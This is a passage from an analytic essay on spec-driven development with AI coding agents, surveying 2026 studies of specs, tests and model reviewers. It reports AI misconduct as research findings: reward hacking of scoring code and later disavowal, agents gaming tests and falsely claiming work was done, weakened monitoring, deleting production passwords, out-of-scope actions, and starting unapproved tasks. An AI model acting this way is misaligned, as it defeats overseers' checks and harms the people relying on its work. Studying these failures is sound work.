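A team can guard against both problems by first writing a test that fails under the old rule, as Fernandez did for new features. If the rule changed from 30 to 90 days, the team would add a test for day 60 and run it before changing the code. If the test passes immediately, either the program already follows the new rule or the test doesn't distinguish the new rule from the old one.

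In *What I think so far about Spec Driven Development*, Jeremy D. Miller (2026), who develops programming tools, rejects the idea that AI is bringing back waterfall. Miller favours "executable specifications", documents that people can read and a computer can run as tests. When a team changes the period in such a document, the old program fails the tests until someone updates it. This makes some kinds of decay hard to overlook, provided that the team changes the document. It doesn't help with requirements that nobody has thought to include or that no test can check.

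Formal methods similarly require people to keep the code consistent with its formal description. Eisele also tried two such methods on a Java inventory program. A model checker, which searches possible sequences of events, found one in which two callers could both reserve the last item. A separate proof confirmed an arithmetic rule. Neither showed that the Java code matched its formal description, so Eisele still needed tests and a review to check that.

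### Keeping the specification or discarding it

Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners handled specs in three ways once the code existed. Some kept one spec and revised it to keep it current, some kept a growing record of changes, and a few discarded their specs. Most tool makers kept current specs, while tool users were divided. Böckeler found in 2025 that spec-driven approaches were often vague about how teams should maintain their specs, and Spec Kit's documentation did not cover the choice until June 2026.

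After six months, a project may have both its code and a second system of requirements, designs and task lists that few people have kept up to date. Eisele prefers a short "change brief" describing the difference between the current program and the next version. It covers the intended outcome, the affected parts of the system, any new constraints, the acceptance criteria for risky behaviour and the decisions that still need human judgment. The team revises the brief as building reveals new facts, and discards most of it at release.

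Requirements that must last go where a violation will cause a visible failure, because someone has to fix a failed check but can ignore an outdated design document. For example, a rule about valid data becomes a database constraint, and a security rule becomes an access policy.

Code shows what a program does but not whether anyone wanted it. Eisele acknowledges that an agent can't infer from the code why one export runs every night for a single customer, and that other systems may come to depend on a bug that has behaved the same way for three years. For these cases, Eisele keeps a few short notes on the reasons for important decisions.

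Archiving every change doesn't guarantee that the reasons are recorded. According to Agarwal and colleagues, most archived changes are agent-written descriptions of what changed, not why. Old records kept beside the code can also mislead an agent that mistakes an outdated intention for a current one. If the shop's first export leaves out cancelled orders and nobody notes the reason, the next agent can see the omission in either the archive or the code, but it can't tell whether anyone at the shop chose it.

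## When the same model writes the specification, the tests and the code

When one model writes the spec, the tests and the code, a misunderstanding in the spec can carry over into the other two. The code then matches the spec and passes the tests but doesn't do what the requester wanted, and the team has no mismatch between spec and program to show them that something is wrong.

### How one misreading passes every check

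Suppose that on 5 December 2026 the shop's manager asks for a button that lets customers download "last year's orders". The manager is thinking of tax returns and means the calendar year 2025. The work could then go like this:

1. The model takes "last year" to mean the past 365 days.
2. It writes the criterion "WHEN a customer requests a download THE SYSTEM SHALL include only orders from the previous 365 days".
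3. It derives two tests from the criterion. An order from 100 days ago must appear in the file, and an order from 400 days ago must not.
4. It writes code that passes both tests.
5. An automated reviewer compares the code with the spec and finds no difference.

Both tests are wrong. The order from 100 days ago was placed in August 2026 and the one from 400 days ago in October 2025, so the file should contain the second and not the first. A program that did what the manager wanted would fail both tests, and an agent that happened to write such a program would probably change it to make them pass.

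The criterion is also precise and easy to test. The request was ambiguous, but the ambiguity disappeared in the second step, so a tool that searches the criteria for vague wording would find nothing to flag.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a model misreads one request in ten. If the criteria, the tests and the code each came from an independent reading of the request, agreement among them would be strong evidence that the model had read it correctly. The table compares that case with one in which the tests and code follow the criteria. It assumes that independent misreadings are always wrong in the same way, so it understates how reliable agreement would be in the first case.

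| | Three independent readings | One reading used for all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 90% |
| All three wrong in the same way | 0.1% | 10% |
| Some disagreement | 27% | 0% |
| Chance of a misreading when all three agree | About 0.14% | 10% |

When the specification, tests and code all follow a single interpretation, their agreement doesn't change the chance that the interpretation is wrong. In 27% of cases, the team also misses a disagreement that would have prompted someone to ask the manager.

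Real cases fall somewhere in between. If *N* readings have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent readings. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents that ran the same model on forecasting questions. Ten such agents were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and three would be worth about 1.3. Forecasting is a different task from reading requirements, but those agents at least answered separately. Tests derived from a spec start from its mistakes.

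### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much a model's earlier output affects its tests. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three sets of programming tasks and dropped any that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they kept the program whose fault was hardest to expose.

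Five models then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the task description and the faulty program, as if the model had just written it, or in a new session that contained only the description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone.

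The models relied on the code even when they also had the description. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only about two percentage points, and asking the models to reason step by step or verify their tests did not make up for showing them the code. Tests written from the description often exercised the faulty behaviour less but still caught more faults, so the difference probably lies in the results the tests expected.

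*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example of a test with the wrong expected result. A function that compares two pieces of text should have returned "true" in a particular case, but a bug made it return "false". A model that had seen the buggy version wrote a test requiring "false".

These results favour writing tests before code, as many spec-driven teams do. Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones. The descriptions in the experiment were also correct, whereas in the download example the tests are written before the code and are still wrong, because they are based on the misread criterion.

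### Specifications that copy a faulty program

The same problem can arise when a model writes a spec for code that already exists. Five of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed had an agent reconstruct specs this way, and a team might do the same to update an outdated spec.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with formal specifications, which a program called a verifier can compare with code by mathematical proof. The study used 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Three models received a program and the contest's description of the problem, and wrote a specification without being told whether the program was correct.

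A faulty program should fail verification against a specification that is faithful to the description. If the program passes, the specification is either too weak to expose the fault or describes what the faulty program does.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs that received a faithful specification | 26.0% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| Share of well-formed specifications for faulty programs that copied the fault | 3.7% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
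| Faulty programs that passed verification | 3.7% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| Correct programs that passed verification | 25.2% | 14.6% | 15.6% |

Specifications therefore copied the code's fault fairly rarely, but this accounted for most of the dangerous cases, in which a faulty program passed. Of those 185 programs, 111 passed with a specification that followed the code and 74 with one that was too weak.

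Copying may be more common than these figures suggest. Another 368 specifications failed verification even though they accepted most of the faulty programs' wrong results in test runs, and some of these may also have copied the code's behavior. The researchers sorted the specifications automatically, and the labels agreed only moderately with people's judgments. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped.

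The last two rows of the table show how strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct. With GPT-5.5, a correct program was about seven times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so a pass was useful evidence. With GPT-5.4-mini, a correct program was only 1.6 times as likely to pass. A failure was weak evidence of a fault with any of the models, because roughly 75% to 85% of the correct programs failed too.

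The models could often recognise a mismatch when they looked for one directly. In a smaller comparison, Wang and colleagues had a model describe in plain language what a program does at each point, then judge whether the program meets the requirement. GPT-5.5 approved 87.5% of the correct programs and only 6.4% of the faulty ones this way. But the contest descriptions were detailed and correct. A reviewer who compares the download code with the 365-day criterion has no such description, and could not notice the problem without the manager's original request.

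### From a missing criterion to specification gaming

An agent that honestly misreads a request builds what it thinks the request means, while an agent that games the specification exploits something the criteria leave out.

Suppose a spec requires an order export to start downloading within two seconds but doesn't require the file to contain every order. Collecting ten years of orders takes longer than that, so an agent could meet the limit by including only the latest 100. The file would be the same whether the agent misread the request as asking for recent orders or gamed the spec by cutting the file short to pass the test.

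METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the task, and that disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Asking a model whether the shop would want a truncated file might therefore expose gaming, but it wouldn't expose a misreading, because a model that had misunderstood the request would answer yes.

Agents can also neglect an explicit requirement if no test covers it. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another. The instructions required a library that other programs could reuse. The researchers wrote 222 tests of the table's behaviour and ran them on a demonstration page, since a library does nothing visible until a program uses it.

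In 12 of the 18 runs, the agents could run these tests while working but couldn't read them. Eleven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the 11, the agent had put some or all of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the corresponding parts of the library were unused or missing. One run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, yet the agent reported that it had implemented the table's components.

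Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. In another run, where the page did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

They don't call this cheating, because the tests were genuine and the agents passed them. GPT-5.5 did it in five of its six runs with the tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 in two of six. These are too few runs to compare the models reliably, but they show that an agent can get a near-perfect score without producing what was requested.

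In the other six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and had to decide for themselves how to check their work. They built real libraries and wrote their own unit tests, but the libraries lacked 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours, which looks more like weak checking than gaming. One agent considered testing the table in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

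### How often agents game their checks

Rates of gaming vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

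Besides specification gaming, Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The deletion freed space as requested but defeated the purpose of the request, much as the truncated export does.

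Figures from everyday use are lower, though they measure different behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. In the public part of the data, agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions, for example by declaring unfinished work done, and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%.

None of these measurements isolates cases where an agent gamed criteria it had drafted. Gray Swan's researchers write their own benchmarks, the models METR tested exploited METR's scoring code, and the Microsoft researchers wrote the 222 tests. The six runs without those tests come closest because the agents chose their own checks, but the researchers didn't measure whether the agents gamed those checks.

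An agent that drafts its own criteria can also cheat by writing ones that are easy to meet or by changing them later. How often agents do this is unknown. A model that rarely cheats on somebody else's test may also rarely cheat on its own, but it can still misread the request.

### Reviewers in a new session

A simple remedy is to have the model review its work in a new session, without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under several conditions.

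| Reviewer | F1 score | Missing functions found |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% | 19% |
| Same session, first review | 27.1% | 20% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 14% |

Reviewing in a new session was clearly better than reviewing a second time in the same session, but its small advantage over a first review could be due to chance. In all three conditions the model missed at least four-fifths of the planted omissions. The scoring matched reviews to errors by location and shared keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings that were worded differently.

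This seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' result, in which a new session made a large difference. But their new session contained the task description without the faulty code, while Song's contained only the finished work. The information given to the reviewer may matter more than whether the session is new. A fresh reviewer given the 365-day criterion and the matching code will approve them, whereas one given the manager's words might ask what "last year" means.

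Planted errors are also a lenient test for this purpose, because a reviewer can find an off-by-one error or a contradiction by reading only the work. To notice a misreading, the reviewer has to check the work against the original request, and a reviewing model may misread that request in the same way as the model that wrote the spec.

### Reviewers from another developer

A different model might read the request differently. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models from OpenAI and Google review the same 30 pieces. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash did no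 better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Models from different developers still share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. One suggested reason is that all three learned from much of the same public text. If most of that text uses "last year" in one sense, a model from another developer may read the phrase the same way. A second model can still catch some mistakes. In Zietsman's experiment, Gemini caught the swapped fuel reserves that Claude had endorsed.

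Model reviewers can also reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements. Across a few prompts and benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted at most 7% of the faulty programs but rejected 26% to 62% of the correct ones.

The rates depended on the benchmark and on how the researchers phrased the question. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it answered only yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and repair any fault.

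Across all five models, 14% of the explanations for wrongly rejecting a program cited a requirement that wasn't in the task. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But if a model like these reviews a spec for omissions and an agent acts on every objection, invented requirements can end up in the spec.

### An automated reviewer at every stage

In Abdo and Brom's audit-trail study of long projects, the AI reviewer reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents on first review, including all four specs. It did so for 14 of the 16 documents that came before building started.

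These reviews all come from work on two technical books, a research dossier and the research paper itself. The workflow's software projects left no reviewer reports to analyse. The 15 of 20 figure is therefore evidence that a model finds fault with AI-drafted specs outside software, but only indirect evidence about specs for programs.

The most common blocking complaints about specs were unproven technical claims and subjective acceptance criteria, both of which a reviewer can see in the text. Nobody checked whether the complaints were justified. In the cases with surviving records, the reviewer almost always ran the same model as the agent that wrote the documents.

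The reviewer was also less independent than it was designed to be. In 39 of 81 recorded requests for a review, the agent in charge had added its own text, such as summaries of earlier findings and assurances that it had fixed them. These assurances could influence the reviewer's judgment, although the study didn't measure whether they did.

Agents sometimes found a problem and no one acted on it. In one of the books, agents noted during four tasks that the text never referred to two of a chapter's figures. The agent in charge copied the note into its log each time, but the problem remained until the authors read the chapter.

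Separate sessions did help with the research paper. They reviewed the manuscript without access to the earlier analysis, compared it with the data, and found unsupported claims, which Abdo and Brom then corrected. Abenhaïm's repeated audits likewise compared documents with code, but only running the program could show whether the panel behaved as wanted.

### Tests that the builder cannot see

Withholding some tests from the builder makes gaming harder. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent one set of tests and keeps another for the final evaluation. The visible tests cover individual features, and the withheld ones cover combinations of features that the spec also requires. The benchmark measures gaming as

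pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on withheld tests.

An agent that passes every visible test and 70% of the withheld ones has a gap of 30 percentage points. An honest agent could also leave a gap if it found the combinations difficult, so the size of the gap doesn't show why the program failed.

The measure can't detect a misreading shared by the program and both sets of tests. If one model writes both sets from the 365-day criterion, the program passes all of them and the gap is zero. The withheld tests need to come from a different source, such as the requester's own examples.

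Withholding all the tests has a drawback too. When Ma and colleagues' agents couldn't run the researchers' tests, they built real libraries but left out many behaviours. A team could let the agent run some tests and separately check for behaviours those tests don't cover, as the researchers did by disabling parts of the library.

Another approach is to generate code and tests separately and discard the tests that conflict with the consensus. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes such a method and examines 100 invalid model-written tests, 28 of which checked for behaviour that the specification didn't require. Like Kiro's comparison of translations, the method can't remove an added requirement that appears in every attempt.

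### What a person can add

A person can supply information that isn't in any of the model's documents. Before the agent drafts anything, the manager could give the example of a customer who downloads the file on 5 December 2026 and should receive the orders from January to December 2025. This example contradicts the 365-day criterion, so it would expose the misreading even if the spec, tests and code all agreed.

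Suppose that examples like this expose 80% of misreadings. If the model has misread ten out of 100 requests, the examples would expose eight. Two of the remaining 92, or about 2%, would still be misread. Another test derived from the model's own reading would leave the share misread at 10%.

Approving the model's criteria adds less, because people often read drafts quickly and miss faults even when they read closely. The agent can also misread the approval. In one of Abdo and Brom's book projects, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. The authors replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc.", and the agent took this as consent to replace the figures.

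The agent added four tasks to a plan that the authors had approved. This time the automated reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The agent edited them and started the work within two minutes without asking the authors. They later ordered it to restore the original figures.

The reviewer had caught the problem, but the workflow relied on the agent to obey its instructions and wait for approval. Abdo and Brom suggest that ordinary software should enforce such stops and send the reviewer only the document and its stage. They haven't tested this, but it would have stopped the new tasks until the authors approved them, and the authors could have corrected the misunderstanding before the agent replaced any figures.

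## Measured effects of written specifications on the work

If fuller specifications narrow the specification gap, the finished work should have fewer faults, need less rework or satisfy the requester more often. Several studies from 2026 report such benefits, but most compare work that differed in more than its specifications, and some did not involve AI-drafted specifications.

### Open-source projects with better specifications

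In *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) scored the specs, plans and task lists of 114 open-source projects that use such documents to guide AI agents. Each project received 0 to 3 points on each of ten qualities, for a maximum of 30. Seven of the qualities come from an international standard for requirements. For example, a requirement that queries return within five seconds on networks of up to 500 devices counts as unambiguous. Two researchers who independently scored the same projects gave identical marks a little over 80% of the time.

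The researchers then compared the scores with the code and its history. They took the figures for bugs, vulnerabilities and complexity from SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it.

| Median per project | Score 18 or below | Score 19 to 22 | Score 23 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Suspected vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
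| Complexity (number of branching paths) per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |

Across all the projects, those with higher scores tended to have slightly fewer bugs, but the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups could be due to chance. Those two groups differed reliably in vulnerabilities, but the middle group had the most vulnerabilities, and there was no reliable trend across all the projects.

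The results for complexity and bug fixes are more consistent, but the relationships are weak. The correlation between a project's score and its share of bug fixes was −0.21, so the scores account for about 4% of the variation in how projects rank on bug fixes (0.21² ≈ 0.04).

SonarQube also cannot check code against what anyone wanted, so an order export that lets customers download other people's orders could pass its scan. The share of bug fixes is more relevant, because a missing requirement often leads to a later repair. But Claudino and colleagues identified repairs by commit messages that began with words such as "fix", and projects word those messages differently.

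The score is also a poor measure of completeness. Completeness contributes only three of the 30 points, and the researchers judged it against each document's own scope. A spec for the shop's export that left out merged accounts could still get full marks. The study didn't separate AI-drafted specs from human-written ones.

Hill's study of 88,052 pull requests is far larger but measures specifications even less directly. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, Hill identified spec-driven work by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document or structured requirements in the pull request's description. These signs show whether a team recorded its intentions but not how complete the record was, since a linked issue might be one sentence long.

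### Tests written from AI-drafted contracts

*Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (Tufano, McClure and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Google that compared two agents writing tests for existing code. The agents both used Gemini 3 Flash and the same tools, and differed only in whether they wrote a specification first. The specification was a contract in ordinary language that listed each function's preconditions and postconditions. The agent that wrote it then suggested a test for every condition that no existing test covered.

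The researchers collected 90 bugs that people had reported in Google's production software. For each bug, they gave the agents the repaired code without its tests and told them nothing about the bug. They counted the bug as detected if the tests an agent wrote all passed on the repaired code and at least one failed on the old, faulty code.

| | Direct testing | Contract first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs detected in one run | 36.9% | 41.1% |
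| Bugs detected in at least one of five runs | 53.4% | 63.2% |
| Branches of the code that the tests exercised | 46.4% | 48.9% |
| Tokens used over all runs | 243.9 million | 336.7 million |

The difference after one run could be due to chance, but the one after five runs was statistically significant. Over five runs, the contract-first agent detected 12 bugs that the direct agent missed, and missed three that the direct agent detected.

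The extra tokens probably don't explain the whole gain. Three contract-first runs detected 56.6% of the bugs and would have used fewer tokens (about 202 million) than five direct runs.

This is good evidence that an AI-drafted spec can help even when nobody reviews it. The method allows a developer to correct the contract before the agent writes tests, but the researchers skipped that step. But the agent had a great advantage over one that drafts a spec for a new feature, because it could read code in which somebody had already fixed the bug. The experiment therefore tested completeness against code, not against intent.

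Even so, many of the contracts omitted the condition that the bug had violated. A model with access to the actual repair judged that, on average, 61% of the contracts contained it. For 19 of the 90 bugs, none of the five contracts did.

In 141 runs, the contract lacked the condition and the tests missed the bug. The contract left out an entire method in 35 of these runs and error handling in 32. In the others, it left out a change to the data, an exact value or a constraint such as the order of two steps.

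The tests detected the bug in 151 of the 275 runs (55%) in which the contract contained the condition, and in 34 of the other 175 (19%). Tufano and colleagues take this as support for writing contracts first. It is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two agents, because a bug that is easy to describe may also be easy to detect.

### Libraries that passed their own tests

In *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, Ding and Stevens (2026) describe 44 Python modules that they built with AI to replace popular libraries. Each module is a single file that needs only Python's standard library. By their account, a developer writes and freezes a contract for the module, a model then writes the code, and a separate session writes tests from the contract alone. The researchers also compared each module's behaviour with the original library's.

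All 44 modules passed their own tests. The researchers then ran the modules against human-written test suites that the models had no access to, and the results were very different.

| Module | Human tests passed | What the contract settled |
|---|---|---|
| Reader for YAML files | 67 of 67 | A standardised or tightly specified interface |
| Reader for settings files | 53 of 56 | A standardised or tightly specified interface |
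| Markdown converter | 80 of 110 | The core behaviour, but not some ambiguous or extended syntax |
| Retrying failed operations | 7 of 36 | The function, but not the names and types of its parameters |
| File locking | 0 of 13 | The function, but not the names and types of its parameters |

The low scores come largely from mismatched names. A test that calls a function by one name fails if the module uses another, even if the function works. In 33 of 40 modules, the human tests used names that the contract had not specified. Ding and Stevens call this an omission of metadata rather than a fault in behaviour.

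But they had set out to build modules that could replace the original without other changes to the program. Someone who wanted that would reject a module with different names, so these are false acceptances in the sense used earlier. They also seem easy to prevent, because someone only has to copy the names from the original library into the contract.

Ding and Stevens conclude that specification quality matters more than the choice of model. They write that adding details to a contract improved results on the human tests more than switching to a stronger model, but they give no figures. It is also unclear who wrote the contracts. Ding and Stevens say the developer did when they describe their method, but they refer to "generated specifications" in their results.

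A frozen contract can help keep invented requirements out of the program. When AI reviewers saw a change without a contract, they reported 19 to 34 findings per module, and acting on them lowered compatibility with outside tests by 5.5 percentage points. After the researchers required every finding to refer to a clause of the contract or to code quality, reviewers reported four or five, and compatibility no longer fell. Reviewers could still raise concerns about the contract itself, but in these runs they raised none.

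### Telling an agent where to stop

A short piece of text can also keep an agent from doing things nobody asked for. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary tasks that didn't require touching anything outside the task. In one, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords, and it deleted everything.

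The researchers prepared 76 such tasks in two versions, which were identical except that one ended with a block of text stating what the agent was allowed to do and what was out of scope.

| Model in Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions with the block | Without the block |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The task, tools and model stayed the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the text. The usual size of the effect is much less certain, because the researchers chose the 76 tasks by hand and say the effect is probably larger there than elsewhere. In a broader set of 500 tasks, which also varied the wording, files and distractions, GLM-4.6 acted out of scope in 14.4% of the tasks with no statement of scope and about 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could be due to chance.

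The rules built into the tool mattered more. On the 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent tool that requires confirmation before it continues.

A newer experiment again found a large effect. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) gave three agents 128 requests each. Adding a statement of scope reduced the number of runs that ended with out-of-scope changes to zero, from 13 for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. It also raised the share of Claude Code's runs that ended in the expected state from 25% to 94%. The paper contrasts this with a study that clarified only the terms for parts of the environment. Agents in that study still changed the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything, so it matters which details people write down.

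These results support writing limits down, but they don't show that those limits were complete. Qu and colleagues counted an action as out of scope only if it matched a violation they had listed in advance. The 0.0% therefore means that none of the 76 runs included a listed violation. They acknowledge that their method can't cover boundaries that nobody can list before a run.

Likewise, a scope statement for the shop's order export could keep the agent away from other features and still leave out the rule about whose orders the file may contain.

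Agents also break written limits. Abdo and Brom report that agents given a list of permitted files left only one undeclared change in the project folder across nine pieces of work, and an automatic file comparison caught it. But the study had no comparison group, and the check could miss a second change to a file that agents had been permitted to alter in an earlier task. Abdo and Brom also cite ANCHOR, a benchmark on which the best system met 70.1% of individual constraints but met all of them in only 19.0% of tasks.

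### Costs and benefits in practice

Most practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that written specifications improved reliability. Tool users described less debugging and rework, and longer tasks with less supervision. Tool makers emphasised that an agent with a spec doesn't start "from zero every time". A few practitioners disagreed, including one who found direct prompting "way better" than detailed plans.

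The figures quoted earlier, two to three times the tokens and about twice the time, come from a single Reddit post. The team had used the method for months and wrote in the same post, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". The code may still have improved, because a team may lack the measurements to detect an improvement. But the post is one of the few reports from people who tried to compare the two ways of working.

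Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how much rework it prevents. If a spec-driven run takes twice as long as a direct one, it makes up the difference when it prevents, on average, repairs that would take as long as one direct run. Many practitioners described such a trade-off, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure the savings. One participant complained that planning used 80% of the tokens. Another doubted that the method saved any time, because checking the code still took just as long.

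The time can also move to testing. In *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026), the development agency OrangeLoops describes using GitHub's Spec Kit with Claude Code on a project of 195 tasks. The agent generated a working backend and a first version of a mobile app in about two hours. Testing, debugging, reviewing and stabilising the program then took four days. OrangeLoops didn't also build the project without a spec, so we can't tell whether four days was more or less than usual. Scott Logic's trial did include that comparison, and the spec-driven version took far more human time. In Abenhaïm's refactoring, most of the work went into audits.

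None of the studies discussed here measured the widely repeated figure of up to 50% fewer errors with specifications. The nearest results are from Claudino and colleagues, who found a 42% lower share of bug fixes and a 48% lower density of suspected vulnerabilities. Both results come from comparing different projects, not the same work with and without a spec.

### Other explanations for the benefits

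Better specifications may be correlated with better results even if the specifications have no effect. One reason is that models improved while teams were adopting the method. A participant in Agarwal and colleagues' study concluded that the gain "has largely to do with models becoming so much better".

Another reason is that careful teams that write clear requirements may also review their code, test it and keep its structure simple. The projects with the highest scores in Claudino and colleagues' study had about four times as many contributors as those with the lowest. The researchers suggest that good specs may attract contributors, but also that larger projects may invest more in their specs. They didn't adjust for size, age or programming language, and they treat the results as "hypothesis-generating".

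Easy tasks are also easier to specify. Suppose a team has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and an agent succeeds at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones regardless of the spec. The team writes complete specs for 40 of the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete spec | 40 | 10 | 32 + 2 = 34 | 68% |
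| Incomplete spec | 10 | 40 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 32% |

Tasks with complete specs succeeded more than twice as often, even though the specs had no effect. The 55% and 19% detection rates in the Google experiment could partly reflect the same pattern. For about two-thirds of the bugs, the agent that tested directly detected the bug either in every run or in none, so the difficulty of the bug clearly mattered a great deal. A fairer test would compare runs on the same bug with and without the condition in the contract.

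The Python libraries raise a similar problem, because YAML has a detailed public standard and models have probably seen a lot of code that reads it. A model might therefore build a good YAML reader even from a loose contract. Ding and Stevens also found that simple modules typically took one to three rounds of work with the model, while the largest took five to ten or more and always needed a person to design their structure.

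The studies differ in how many of these explanations they rule out.

| Study | Who wrote the text | What stayed the same | Main remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudino and colleagues | People and AI, not separated | Little beyond the general way of working | Larger or more careful teams |
| Tufano and colleagues, comparison of agents | AI, with no human review | Bugs, model and tools | The agent benefits from analysing the code first, whether or not it keeps the contract |
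| Ding and Stevens | The developer, by their account of the method | The general workflow | Familiar libraries are easier to specify and to build |
| Qu and colleagues, 76 paired tasks | The researchers | Tasks, model and tools | The chosen tasks were unusually sensitive to the text |
| Agarwal and colleagues' interviews | Mostly AI, with varying human review | Nothing | Better models |

The two most tightly controlled experiments both found that additional text helped. In both, however, the correct answer existed before anyone wrote the text, either in repaired code or in a list of forbidden actions. A requester who wants a new feature often has no such answer to draw on.

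Claudino and colleagues propose a benchmark that could isolate the effect of leaving out a single requirement. Researchers would give agents the same task with the requirement stated clearly, stated vaguely or left out, and record whether each agent asks about it, makes an acceptable choice or violates it. Repeating the comparison across models would show which omissions newer agents can handle by themselves. Measuring the specification gap as well would require requesters to judge the finished programs, including on points that no version of the spec mentioned.
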